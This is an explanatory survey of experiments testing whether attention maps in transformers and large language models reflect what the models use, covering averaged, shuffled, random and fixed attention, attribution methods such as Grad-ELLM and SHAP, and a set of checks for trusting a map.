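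General-purpose language models have no separate cross-attention, because the source text and the translation form one sequence. Some of their heads still align words. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, found a small set of such heads in every language model they studied. Removing these heads sharply reduced translation quality, while removing other heads at random had little effect. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, likewise traced much of the models' translation ability to about 1% of heads. Mostly separate sets of these heads handled choosing the target language and preserving the meaning. Removing a head deletes everything it contributes, so these results show that the heads matter, but not that their attention weights rank the source words correctly.

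At least one working system relies on such heads. *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) describes a simultaneous translator, which has to start writing before the speaker has finished. The system uses the attention of eight heads to judge whether a drafted word depends on speech that it shouldn't use yet. These heads are selected for each language pair by how well they match word alignments. In a diagnostic test, 81% of their attention went to parts of the prompt outside the source, and only 17% to the source. The system uses only the attention to source positions.

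## Do the findings hold for transformers and large language models?

In the recurrent models of 2019, researchers could change every attention weight without changing the hidden states. In a transformer, attention also passes information between words, as the encoder did in the recurrent models. The other main part of each layer, a feed-forward network, processes each position separately, so one word can influence another only through attention.

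Transformers also have many more attention weights than recurrent classifiers. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and each head computes a row of weights for every position. A 20-token sentence therefore has 144 attention maps with 400 weights each, whereas a recurrent classifier has one list of 20 weights. Because each layer's output is the next layer's input, changing the weights in the first layer also changes the hidden states and attention weights in all later layers.

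Attention in a transformer mixes information from different positions and selects, depending on the input, which positions to take that information from. A model could need the mixing without the selection, for example if each word only ever needed information from the word before it. An experiment that disrupts both can't show which one a prediction depended on.

### Shuffled maps and averaged maps

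Vashishth and colleagues extended their shuffling test to transformers. They fine-tuned BERT on a single-sequence task and a pair-sequence task, joining the two texts of each pair into one sequence. For translation, they trained a standard transformer on English and German. They then shuffled the attention weights in more and more layers and measured performance each time.

Changing the attention weights in transformers substantially reduced performance on all three types of task, including text classification, where shuffling the weights had lowered the recurrent models' scores by at most 10.7 points. In the translation model, shuffling cross-attention was among the most damaging changes because it left the decoder with almost no access to the source sentence.

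Vashishth and colleagues explain this with their gate argument, which doesn't apply to self-attention because a position's score depends on which other position supplies the query. A simpler explanation is that shuffling BERT's attention weights breaks its encoder. The nearest equivalent in a recurrent classifier would be to scramble the connections that pass information from word to word, which would probably break that model too. BERT also couldn't adapt, because the weights were shuffled only at test time.

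Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, used a gentler intervention and came to almost the opposite conclusion. They ran a trained model on many unlabelled texts, averaged each head's attention maps entry by entry, and then used that average for every input:

C = (1/N) Σₖ Aₖ

Here Aₖ is the head's map for text k. After every map is replaced, each position still receives information from the others, but in the same proportions for every text. The researchers left the rest of the model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its hidden states for each task.

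They tested BERT and two later models of the same type, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, in two sizes each. Across six tasks, replacing all the attention maps lowered scores by a relative 8% on average. Replacing half of them lowered scores little or not at all, and a few scores rose. The table shows the results for the smaller RoBERTa, including two cruder replacements. One gives each token weights that shrink with distance, and the other removes attention altogether. The last column, calculated from the rounded scores, shows the share of attention's contribution that the averaged maps preserve.

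| Task | Original | Averaged maps | Weights set by distance | No attention | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Paraphrase detection (MRPC) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 40% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Inference (MultiNLI) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 25% |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 91% |
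| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 100% |

The loss averages 8% but varies widely between tasks. On CoLA, where the score is a correlation and guessing gets 0, the loss is 34%. (Hassid and colleagues write that no loss exceeded 20%, by which they may mean 20 points.) On MultiNLI, the model scores 0.66 even without attention, because the classifier on top still combines the hidden states from all positions. The loss there is therefore modest, although the averaged maps preserve only about a quarter of what attention adds, compared with all of it for parts of speech.

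### Why the two tests disagree

Suppose a model reads ten-word texts. One head always puts 0.9 of its weight on the preceding word and spreads the rest evenly. Another puts 0.9 on whichever word names a place, and that word is equally likely to be in any position. Averaging over many texts leaves the first head's map unchanged but gives the second head a weight of 0.1 at every position. Shuffling the weights disrupts both heads, because the large weight lands on the right word only one time in ten.

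A drop in performance after shuffling therefore shows that the weights have to be in particular places, and a drop after averaging shows that those places have to change with the input.

Many of RoBERTa's heads resemble the first head. About 90% of its averaged maps have a diagonal pattern, in which each token attends mostly to itself or its neighbours. About 40% put most of their weight on the special tokens that mark where the input starts and where each text ends. Maps averaged over MultiNLI texts worked about as well on the other tasks as maps averaged over those tasks' own texts, so the patterns don't depend much on the dataset.

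Two details of Hassid and colleagues' set-up, both absent from the shuffled BERT test, helped the averaged maps. They moved the end-of-text tokens to fixed positions, so that an average could capture attention to them. They also trained the classifier on the altered model's hidden states, so the classifier could adapt to the change.

These results are a reason for caution when reading a single head's heatmap. If the heatmap for one review is close to that head's average, almost any review of the same length would give the same heatmap, including reviews with the opposite label.

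However, the better models lost more from averaging, which suggests that selection contributes to their success. The models also lost more when they had to predict missing words, the task they originally learned. Hassid and colleagues think this is because the models are so specialised in that task that they can't adapt to the change. They cite ELECTRA, a model with a different training objective, whose log perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts words) rose by only 0.44, compared with 1 to 1.5 for the others. But ELECTRA was already much worse at predicting missing words, so it had less accuracy to lose. Another possibility is that predicting a specific missing word often requires finding a related word elsewhere in the text.

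### Random maps

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained transformers from scratch to find out which tasks need learned attention. In their most restricted model, MixiT, each position keeps its own vector and adds a random mixture of the others. Each head's mixing weights are random and fixed, so they are the same for every input. Some are negative, so they aren't attention weights in the usual sense. A second model, Frozen-QK, computes attention normally, but the matrices that produce its queries and keys are never trained. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

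| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | 90.55 | 90.86 | 92.56 |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 98.58 | 100 | 100 |
| Retrieving a value from a list | 100 | 97.01 | 11.24 |
| Following a chain of earlier symbols | 99.99 | 96.73 | 48.58 |

Random attention maps did not reduce performance on Yelp. Dong and colleagues conclude that a model can largely judge sentiment from the words taken together. This is consistent with the small drop in performance when recurrent text classifiers were trained with uniform attention.

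Retrieval is very different. Each input is a list of up to 30 pairs of symbols, a key followed by its value, and then one of the keys again. The model has to give the matching value. Since the lists have between 1 and 30 pairs, picking one of the listed values at random would be right about 13% of the time:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/30) / 30 ≈ 0.133

MixiT's 11.24% is therefore no better than guessing from the list.

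Frozen-QK might seem to show that random attention is enough for retrieval after all. But only two of its matrices are random, and its attention maps still depend on the input. The score between positions i and j is

eᵢⱼ = (W_Q hᵢ) · (W_K hⱼ) / √d

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. W_Q and W_K keep their random starting values, but the hidden states hᵢ and hⱼ change with the words. The model also learns the word embeddings, value matrices and feed-forward networks that produce those hidden states. Training can adjust them until the right pairs of positions get high scores, much as a locksmith can cut a key to fit a lock of any shape.

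Dong and colleagues show one such solution to the retrieval task. In the first layer, each token attends to the token before it, so the hidden state at a value also contains its key. In the second layer, the final key attends to the value whose hidden state contains the same key. Researchers call this arrangement an induction head. MixiT can't form one because its attention weights are the same whichever key comes last.

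Ordinary text falls between these extremes. Perplexity, the usual measure for language models, is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on average. Converted from the published logarithms, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 16 for the standard model, 22 for Frozen-QK and 42 for MixiT. MixiT's perplexity is therefore more than two and a half times the standard model's. Dong and colleagues find it surprising that MixiT comes so close to the standard model, but the two are close only on the log scale (3.73 against 2.78).

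### Language models whose maps ignore the input

Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, separated mixing from selection in language models with about 500 million parameters. They trained each version from scratch on up to 15 billion tokens and kept the number of parameters the same.

One version replaces the attention in every layer with a feed-forward network, so it doesn't mix information between tokens. In two others, the attention maps don't depend on the input. These models run a fixed sequence, either random vectors or one unrelated web text, through their layers and take the queries and keys from it. Only the values come from the actual input. A fourth version takes the queries and keys from the input's original word embeddings, which contain no information about context.

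The table gives average accuracy on seven language-understanding tasks, perplexity on WikiText (a set of Wikipedia articles) and accuracy on LAMBADA. In LAMBADA, a model has to predict the last word of a passage, and that word usually depends on something much earlier in the passage.

| Attention in every layer | Seven tasks (%) | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.9 | 38.1 | 22.9 |
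| Fixed maps from random vectors | 48.0 | 84.8 | 1.3 |
| Fixed maps from an unrelated text | 50.0 | 79.1 | 1.4 |
| Queries and keys from word embeddings | 49.4 | 79.9 | 3.3 |
| No mixing | 40.0 | 993.5 | 0.0 |

Without mixing, the model does about as well as random guessing, which would average 39.9% on the seven tasks. Xue and colleagues emphasise that the models with fixed maps recover more than 92% of the standard model's average accuracy. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the model without mixing recovers 77% by the same calculation, even though it has learned nothing useful for these tasks. The fixed maps preserve 68% of the standard model's lead over random guessing when they come from random vectors and 84% when they come from a text.

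The other two columns show that fixed maps more than double the perplexity on WikiText and reduce LAMBADA accuracy from 22.9% to just over 1%. This loss in performance mostly doesn't show up in the results for the other tasks.

Computing queries and keys from word embeddings helps surprisingly little on LAMBADA, even though the resulting attention maps change with the input. The induction head suggests why. To find the word that followed an earlier "Sandra", a model needs a key that contains information about the preceding word, which a key computed only from a word's own embedding lacks. If this is right, selection has to use hidden states that already contain context.

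However, not every layer needs to select. Xue and colleagues also trained models in which every second layer had standard attention. With fixed maps in the remaining layers, LAMBADA accuracy was 22.0% when the maps came from random vectors and 20.3% when they came from unrelated text, and perplexity was about the same as in the standard model. Even with no mixing in those layers, accuracy was 20.8%. But when only the last layer had standard attention and the rest had fixed maps from random vectors, accuracy fell to zero.

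*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) applies a similar idea to individual heads. During training, it replaces selected heads in language models with input-averaged patterns and keeps ordinary attention in the others.

### Sigmoid attention and LAMBADA

LAMBADA also features in a comparison of 19 changes to the transformer. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens each and repeated some of the runs with 3 billion parameters. One change replaces softmax with a sigmoid, so the weights no longer have to sum to 1:

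αᵢ = σ(eᵢ + b) / n

Here b is a learned number and n is the length of the sequence.

The sigmoid model's loss when predicting ordinary text was only about 2.3% higher than the standard model's. But its accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 42% to nearly zero, and its average over 12 tasks fell from 48.3% to 32.2%. At 3 billion parameters, the average fell from 49.9% to 31.9%.

Zhao and colleagues argue that sigmoid attention is too diffuse to pick out the one token that LAMBADA requires. No weight can exceed 1/n, or about 0.001 in a 1,024-token text. But sigmoid attention can still concentrate on one token within this limit. If one position has a score of 10 and the other 1,023 have scores of −10, with b at 0, the first gets 96% of the total weight. The rest of the network could make up for the small total by learning larger value vectors.

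Their figures also don't fit a problem specific to LAMBADA. An average drop of 16.1 points over 12 tasks adds up to 193 points, of which LAMBADA accounts for 42. The other 11 tasks must have lost about 14 points each on average, not the 3 to 8 that Zhao and colleagues report. A score of 32% is also roughly what guessing would achieve on these tasks, which would be odd for a model that predicts text almost normally.

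The formula suggests that the collapse could come from a change in input length. Every training sequence had 1,024 tokens. If n is the length of the current input at test time, a 100-token prompt produces weights about ten times as large as those the model learned to use. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about what kind of attention LAMBADA needs.

Softpick, another modification in the same study, is easier to interpret. It subtracts 1/n from each softmax weight and sets negative results to zero, so only above-average weights remain nonzero. This slightly improved the average, from 48.3% to 49.2% at 1.2 billion parameters (over three runs each) and from 49.9% to 50.8% at 3 billion (one run each). Models trained this way evidently don't need the many small weights in an ordinary attention map, as long as they can still form peaks.

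### Redirecting attention in trained language models

Instead of training new models, Dangal and Shakya redirected attention in existing ones. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, they tested the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation help language models carry information across a sentence. They added a bonus δ to the attention score of every such token, in all heads and layers:

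αⱼ = softmax(eⱼ + δ) for function tokens, and softmax(eⱼ) for the rest

The softmax runs over all the scores together. With the largest bonus, δ = 2, a function token's exponentiated score becomes 7.4 times as large before rescaling. The measured weight on function tokens five positions back rose by 16% to 24%.

| Model | Parameters | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | No significant improvement |
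| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.32 billion | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 worse at longer ones |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3.21 billion | Up to 5.0 points worse |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain, not how much attention they receive. Inserting a comma at a clause boundary did less damage to GPT-2's predictions than inserting a random word. They reason that a new token gives the model a new hidden state to compute with, while extra attention to an existing token does not.

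The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The LLaMA results come from two runs per model, and Dangal and Shakya checked the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results are for distances of 40 or more. It is also unclear what the points in the table measure. Dangal and Shakya describe the effects as changes in "degradation", which they define elsewhere as the decline of attention with distance. If the table uses the same definition, the experiment doesn't directly measure predictions.

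They also compared how well models retrieve a fact. Each text contained four invented names, and the model had to rank the right one above the other three. With the fact 80 tokens away, OPT succeeded in 84.0% of trials and the smaller LLaMA in 58.5%. LLaMA's attention also declines faster with distance. At 80 tokens it is 90% below its level at five tokens, compared with 82% for OPT. One would therefore expect LLaMA to retrieve worse, although Dangal and Shakya present this result as the opposite of what one would predict from attention. The better evidence for their view is that both models retrieved distant facts more often than near ones, although the facts were also further apart from each other in those trials.

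### Larger models

Experiments on larger models have made less drastic changes. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) covers four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The method stores the keys and values of some heads and uses them to estimate the rest. This halved the memory used by keys and values but lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks by 4.5 to 5.5 points in Falcon3-10B and Qwen3-32B, and by more in Llama-3.1 8B.

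Estimating the keys did much less harm than estimating the values. Keys help determine the attention weights, and values supply the content those weights combine, so errors in the weights seem to harm these models less than errors in the content. But the estimated keys still change with the input, so the result doesn't show that a 32-billion-parameter model could work with fixed attention maps.

Two other studies altered attention in only some layers. *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Replacing the attention scores in selected layers with preset patterns, or even random noise, did not lower the models' benchmark results. *ART* (2026) replaces uniform attention in the early layers of language models with attention to nearby tokens, and reports better performance on downstream tasks. Both results are compatible with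 those of Xue and colleagues, whose models needed standard attention in only some layers.

### Is it looking things up that requires selection?

Transformers do not follow the rule suggested by the recurrent models of 2019, that attention matters when there are two texts and hardly matters when there is one. MixiT, whose attention map is fixed, failed completely at retrieval from a list, even though that task involves a single sequence. It did perfectly at adding two numbers. The digits that have to be combined are in the same positions in every sum, so a fixed map can bring them together.

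A better predictor may be whether the task requires a lookup, meaning that the answer depends on the content of one item whose position varies between inputs. Retrieval requires this, and so does LAMBADA when the missing word appears earlier in the passage. Sentiment classification usually doesn't, because the evidence is spread over the whole review.

The hypothesis also fits the recurrent models that were most sensitive to altered attention. These models translated content words, answered questions about a story or recognised positive diabetes cases, and each of these tasks involves finding a few particular words.

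Dong and colleagues propose using MixiT to test whether a task requires this kind of reasoning about the context. The test is useful, but it can't also be evidence for the hypothesis. If we define a lookup task as any task on which fixed maps fail, the hypothesis is true by definition. The retrieval and addition results are convincing because anyone could have classified those tasks before seeing the scores.

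Natural language tasks are harder to classify in advance. Replacing RoBERTa's attention maps with averages caused the largest relative loss on CoLA, where the model judges whether a single sentence is grammatical. Perhaps the model has to match a verb with its subject, which can be several words away, but calling this a lookup stretches the term. Inference is a mixed case, because only some pairs require the model to compare particular words. The loss of 0.09 on MultiNLI averages over those pairs and others with accidental clues to the label.

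LAMBADA is also weaker support than the retrieval task because Xue and colleagues' fixed maps doubled the perplexity on ordinary text, so the models were worse at predicting words in general. Some of the fall from 22.9% to about 1% may come from this general decline rather than a specific failure to find the right word. A fairer test would compare a fixed-map model with a smaller standard model of the same perplexity. If the smaller model did much better on LAMBADA, the fixed-map model's trouble selecting the right word would be the likely reason.

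Even when a task requires a lookup, only some of the attention maps may be involved. Xue and colleagues' mixed models kept most of their LAMBADA accuracy although half of their layers used the same maps for every passage. A heatmap from one of those layers would look the same whatever the missing word was.

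## When can an attention map be trusted?

Most people who look at an attention map check whether the highlighted words make sense. Vashishth and colleagues tested this check on IMDB film reviews and bAbI stories with questions. For each dataset, they mixed 100 ordinary attention maps with 100 shuffled ones and asked annotators whether the three words with the most weight were relevant to the model's prediction. The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (which discounts agreement by chance) of 0.84 for IMDB and 0.82 for bAbI. The table gives the percentage of maps in each category.

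| Maps | Right answer, relevant words | Right answer, irrelevant words | Wrong answer, relevant words | Wrong answer, irrelevant words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, original | 79.5 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| IMDB, shuffled | 9.5 | 74.5 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| bAbI, original | 97 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| bAbI, shuffled | 9.5 | 14.5 | 12.5 | 63.5 |

The original maps looked sensible on both datasets, with relevant words in 84% of the IMDB maps and 98.5% of the bAbI maps. But with shuffled weights, the classifier still got 84% of the reviews right, while the question-answering model got only 24% of the questions right.

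Among the shuffled IMDB maps, the classifier was right 85% of the time when the top words looked irrelevant and 79% when they looked relevant. Only about 12 maps looked relevant, too few to make much of the difference, but there is no sign that predictions were better when the map looked relevant. On bAbI, in contrast, the model was right 43% of the time when the shuffled map looked relevant and 19% when it didn't.

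An attention map that highlights sensible words in a film review is therefore weak evidence of what the model used. If "waste" has the most weight, the prediction may depend on that weight. But training also moves attention towards words linked to a label even when the rest of the network could classify the review without that weighting, so "waste" would probably have the most weight in either case. The annotators couldn't tell these cases apart because they could only compare the highlighted words with their own reading of the review.

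The bAbI maps are more credible because accuracy collapsed when the attention weights were moved; the annotators' approval doesn't add to that credibility. Vashishth and colleagues conclude that attention reflects the model's reasoning in tasks with two texts. Their figures support the narrower claim that the bAbI model's accuracy depends on where its attention weights fall.

### Training models to have more faithful maps

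If all the hidden states contain much the same information, it hardly matters which of them gets the weight. Mohankumar and colleagues tried two ways of keeping LSTM hidden states distinct. One removes from each new state the part that points in the same direction as the mean of the earlier states. The other adds a penalty to the training loss:

L = −p(y) + λ × conicity

Here p(y) is the probability of the correct label, conicity measures how similar the hidden states are, and λ was 0.5 for most datasets.

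Decisions changed much sooner in the erasure test with either method on several datasets. Question answering had less room for improvement because ordinary attention already ranked the hidden states well there.

Mohankumar and colleagues also trained a separate network to find a short set of words, called a rationale, from which the classifier could predict almost as accurately as from the whole text. For ordinary LSTMs on IMDB, rationales made up 21.7% of the words and got 47.2% of the attention. With the conicity penalty, they made up 16.9% of the words and got 76.1% of the attention. On Amazon reviews, the penalty raised attention on the rationales from 34.6% to 39.6%, but the rationales also grew from 16.2% to 24.0% of the words, so the average rationale word got less attention than before.

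Annotators preferred the penalised model's heatmap for 72.3% of Yelp reviews, 62.2% of SNLI pairs and 99.0% of bAbI questions. These preferences measure how plausible the heatmaps looked to people. On SNLI, the penalty slightly lowered the correlation between attention and gradients. On bAbI, the unpenalised model's attention already did well in the erasure test, though annotators almost never preferred its heatmaps.

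Tutek and Šnajder suspected that hidden states lose information about their own words because text classification doesn't reward a model for keeping it. They tried attaching each word's embedding to its hidden state, penalising the squared distance between the two, and training the model to predict masked words as well as labels. The table gives F1 in per cent with additive attention, followed by the change in points when they altered the trained model's attention weights.

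| Training | SST, F1 | SST, uniform | SST, shuffled | IMDB, F1 | IMDB, uniform | IMDB, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | −2.8 | −5.0 | 88.3 | −10.0 | −13.4 |
| Embedding attached | 83.7 | −1.9 | −4.7 | 88.3 | −10.2 | −14.0 |
| Distance penalty | 83.5 | −7.0 | −18.0 | 87.1 | −56.2 | −43.3 |
| Masked words | 82.8 | −5.9 | −15.6 | 87.5 | −22.8 | −26.5 |

Attaching the embedding didn't help, probably because the output layer can ignore it. The other two methods made predictions depend much more on the weights and lowered F1 by about one point. The loss of 56.2 points is less dramatic than it looks. It leaves an F1 of 30.9, far below the roughly 67 that comes from labeling every review positive, so the flattened model must have been classifying most reviews as negative.

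A more direct measure is the probability the model would give its predicted label if all the attention went to a single position, averaged over positions. On AG News, this was 0.89 for the ordinary model, so almost any hidden state was enough to classify the article. The distance penalty lowered it to 0.62. Tutek and Šnajder argue that attention is more interpretable when changing the weights easily changes the prediction, because fewer alternative maps can then produce the same prediction. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the remaining map ranks the words correctly, and the two researchers don't claim their methods are foolproof.

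Chrysostomou and Aletras added a score to the model that depends only on the word itself and not on its context:

c = Σᵢ αᵢ s(xᵢ) hᵢ

In the simplest version, the model learns one number for each word in its vocabulary, multiplies the word's embedding by that number and adds up the entries to get s(xᵢ). The table shows the effect on LSTMs, averaged over five datasets and two forms of attention.

| Ranking | Words deleted before the decision changed, ordinary | The same, with word scores | Decisions changed by deleting the top word, ordinary | The same, with word scores |
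|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 56% | 48% | 6.2% | 4.8% |
| Gradients | 44% | 21% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Attention × gradients | 44% | 20% | 8.3% | 12.8% |

The raw weights improved a little on one test and got worse on the other. Judging from the formula, this is because a word's contribution now depends on both αᵢ and s(xᵢ), but a heatmap of the weights shows only αᵢ. The gradient with respect to αᵢ includes s(xᵢ), so the product of the weight and its gradient benefits most. For anaemia notes, ranking by this product reduced the number of deleted words from about 220 to 44.

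Some of this improvement is unrelated to attention. Integrated Gradients and the other methods tested also needed fewer deletions in most of the models with word scores, so these models must change their decisions more readily under several rankings. A fair test of a new training method should therefore also report how much sooner decisions change when words are deleted at random.

All these methods produce a different model, so they can't explain a decision that an ordinary model has already made. They are useful to someone who is about to train a classifier and wants to inspect it later.

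### What the weights leave out

As with the end-of-sentence token in translation, a large weight adds almost nothing when the value vector is very short. A vector that points the wrong way even lowers the score of the predicted answer. If g is the gradient of that score with respect to the head's output, o = Σᵢ αᵢvᵢ, position i contributes roughly

αᵢ (g · vᵢ)

In a recurrent classifier with a linear output layer, vᵢ is the hidden state and g is θ, so this expression is exactly what the position adds to the logit. A small change in αᵢ changes o by that amount times vᵢ, so g · vᵢ is the gradient with respect to αᵢ. Multiplying attention by its gradient, as Serrano and Smith did, therefore gives the same number as combining it with the value vectors.

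Suppose a head puts weights of 0.7 on a full stop, 0.2 on "dull" and 0.1 on "charming", and the model predicts that the review is negative. If g · v is 0.1, 3 and −4 for the three tokens, their contributions are 0.07, 0.60 and −0.40. The full stop has the largest weight but the smallest effect, and "charming" counts against the prediction.

The correction is limited because a gradient describes only small changes, and adding up heads and layers ignores their effects on one another. The value vector at "dull" may also contain information from other words, so the mixing problem remains.

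*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) tested such combinations on BERT classifiers. BERT predicts from the final hidden state of a special classification token, so one version uses only the attention from that token to the words. Another version, the earlier method Grad-SAM, uses the attention between all tokens. SHAP, the main method used for comparison, masks many combinations of words to estimate each word's effect. The table shows comprehensiveness, which is based on how far the predicted label's probability falls when the top-ranked words are masked. Higher scores are better.

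| Ranking | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
| The same, multiplied by gradients | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| All attention multiplied by gradients (Grad-SAM) | 0.152 | 0.115 | 0.086 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Plain attention clearly beats random order, and using gradients improves it by about two thirds or more. The choice of token also matters, since Grad-SAM does no better than plain attention from the classification token on IMDb and AG News. In a companion test that keeps only the top words, SHAP did about as well as the best attention method on SST-2 and better on the other two datasets. However, SHAP has to run the model many times, while the attention methods need one forward and one backward pass.

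### Recent tests on language models

Decoder-only language models, such as Llama and Mistral, write one token at a time. Huang and Chan (2026) adapted the product of attention weight, value vector and gradient to these models in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Their method, Grad-ELLM, computes this product for each new token, sets negative scores to zero and adds up the scores from several layers. It also replaces the softmax weights with less peaked ones.

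Grad-ELLM was compared with random scores and seven other methods, including raw attention from the last layer, on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The deletion test removed words from the top of each ranking and measured how often the model's answer changed. The insertion test added words back in the same order. The table shows where raw attention ranked among the nine.

| Model and test | IMDb | SST-2 | BoolQ |
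|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, deletion | 2nd | 2nd | 7th |
| Llama, insertion | 2nd | 2nd | 6th |
| Mistral, deletion | 1st | 1st | 5th |
| Mistral, insertion | 1st | 1st | 5th |

BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage, so this result reverses the pattern in recurrent models, where attention looked better for question answering than for sentiment. A likely reason is that the recurrent models had a single attention layer between the passage and the answer. In Llama, information from the passage can reach the last position through any of 32 layers, so the answer may be present at that position before the last layer.

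Huang and Chan's main contribution is a correction to a gentler kind of test, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. Methods with higher average scores keep more words, which gives them an unfair advantage. On IMDb, random scores kept 80 words on average and attention kept 17, and the words kept by random scores preserved the output better (0.132 against 0.052). The correction raises each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of words.

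With this correction, Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models when the test removed important words. For one of the models, attention came seventh, below random scores. But BoolQ dominates that average because its scores run from about 1.6 to 2.4, while scores on the other datasets are all below 0.9. Without BoolQ, attention moves up to second place and Grad-ELLM drops to fourth. Grad-ELLM also had an advantage because Huang and Chan chose how many layers to add up separately for each dataset and model, using the same scores they used to compare the methods.

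On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, attention had the best average score of eight methods when the test kept important words, and the second best when it removed them. But on BoolQ it ranked sixth in both tests.

Tests like these have no correct explanation to compare with. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) built cases where the source of the answer is known. In one, a passage falsely places the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" instead of "Newport" must have used the passage, so a good explanation should highlight it. Other cases contain two passages with different false answers, and the explanation should show which passage the model used.

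Across five language models and four datasets, attention and Integrated Gradients were inaccurate in most of these situations. The best method, MechLight, builds its highlights from findings about which components matter, such as the attention head most important for using the context. Both attention and MechLight favoured the earlier of two passages, and all the methods got worse as the context grew longer. MechLight's success suggests that some individual heads are informative even when attention as a whole is unreliable.

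Finding those heads is a separate problem. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train a ranking of a model's internal components, including its attention heads, by how much the output depends on them. Their method leads a public benchmark for this task with a score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A high rank doesn't show that a head's weights rank the words correctly, so readers still have to test its map.

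### How to test a map

The right test depends on what someone wants to claim from the map. The table lists four checks and the claim each can support.

| Check | Encouraging result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model with uniform attention | Performance falls by more than the usual variation between runs | This kind of model needs learned attention for the task |
| Trace how each input reaches the output | Every input has a route that doesn't depend on the weights | A fall in the first check comes from losing the selection of words, not from losing a whole input |
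| Erase the top item, then a random one, and compare | The top item changes the output more | The top of the ranking matters to this model's predictions |
| Train again with different seeds | The maps agree | The map isn't an accident of one training run |

Only erasure on the same input can test whether an attention map explains a single prediction. If erasing the top item has no effect, the text may repeat its evidence. Erasure can then continue down the ranking until the prediction changes, and the number of erasures can be compared with the number needed in a random order and in a ranking by attention multiplied by gradients. Retraining a large transformer may take too much compute. Replacing each head's map with its average over many texts takes less, and tests whether the model needs attention weights that change with the input.

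The seed check should also test different ways of setting the model's starting values. Tutek and Šnajder found that their dot-product attention always became uniform with the software's default starting values for the query, but not with values drawn from a standard normal distribution.

None of these checks is enough if a developer may have trained the model to hide what it uses. An auditor should then change the suspect words in the text itself, for example by swapping the pronouns in a biography, and see whether the prediction changes.

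When Vashishth and colleagues' additive model was retrained with uniform attention on IMDB film reviews, its accuracy fell by about as much as the normal model's reported variation, so it hardly needs learned attention. The review is the only input, and a plain average still passes all of it to the output layer, so missing input doesn't complicate the result. In single-sequence tasks like this one, erasing the item with the most attention changed the output little more than erasing a random one.

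When Wiegreffe and Pinter varied the random seed, the attention maps hardly changed on SST, another sentiment task, but varied a lot on negative diabetes cases, so stability has to be checked separately on IMDB. If the maps are stable there too, a heatmap that highlights "waste" would support the claim that models like this tend to put weight on such words. The map alone would not show that "waste" caused the low score. Showing that would require removing the word from the review and seeing the score rise.

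Retraining with uniform attention nearly halved the accuracy of the question-answering model with separate encoders on bAbI questions that need one fact. But the model fails the second check because the question apparently reaches the classifier only through the attention weights. This can be fixed by connecting the question directly to the output layer and repeating the comparison. Hermann and colleagues' model for CNN articles had such a connection and still did much better with learned attention, so selecting words matters in that task.

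Erasure results also support the map. Removing the top item changed answers much more than removing a random one, so it is reasonable to say that the model's answer depends on the highlighted word. But the map covers only the story, so it can't show whether the model used the name in the question. Changing "Where is Sandra?" to "Where is Daniel?" would test that, because both the weight and the answer should move to Daniel's room if the model uses the name. The seed check is especially worthwhile here because the reported accuracy of 96.1% has a variation of 4.3 points, compared with 0.3 or less for the same model on the two harder bAbI tasks.
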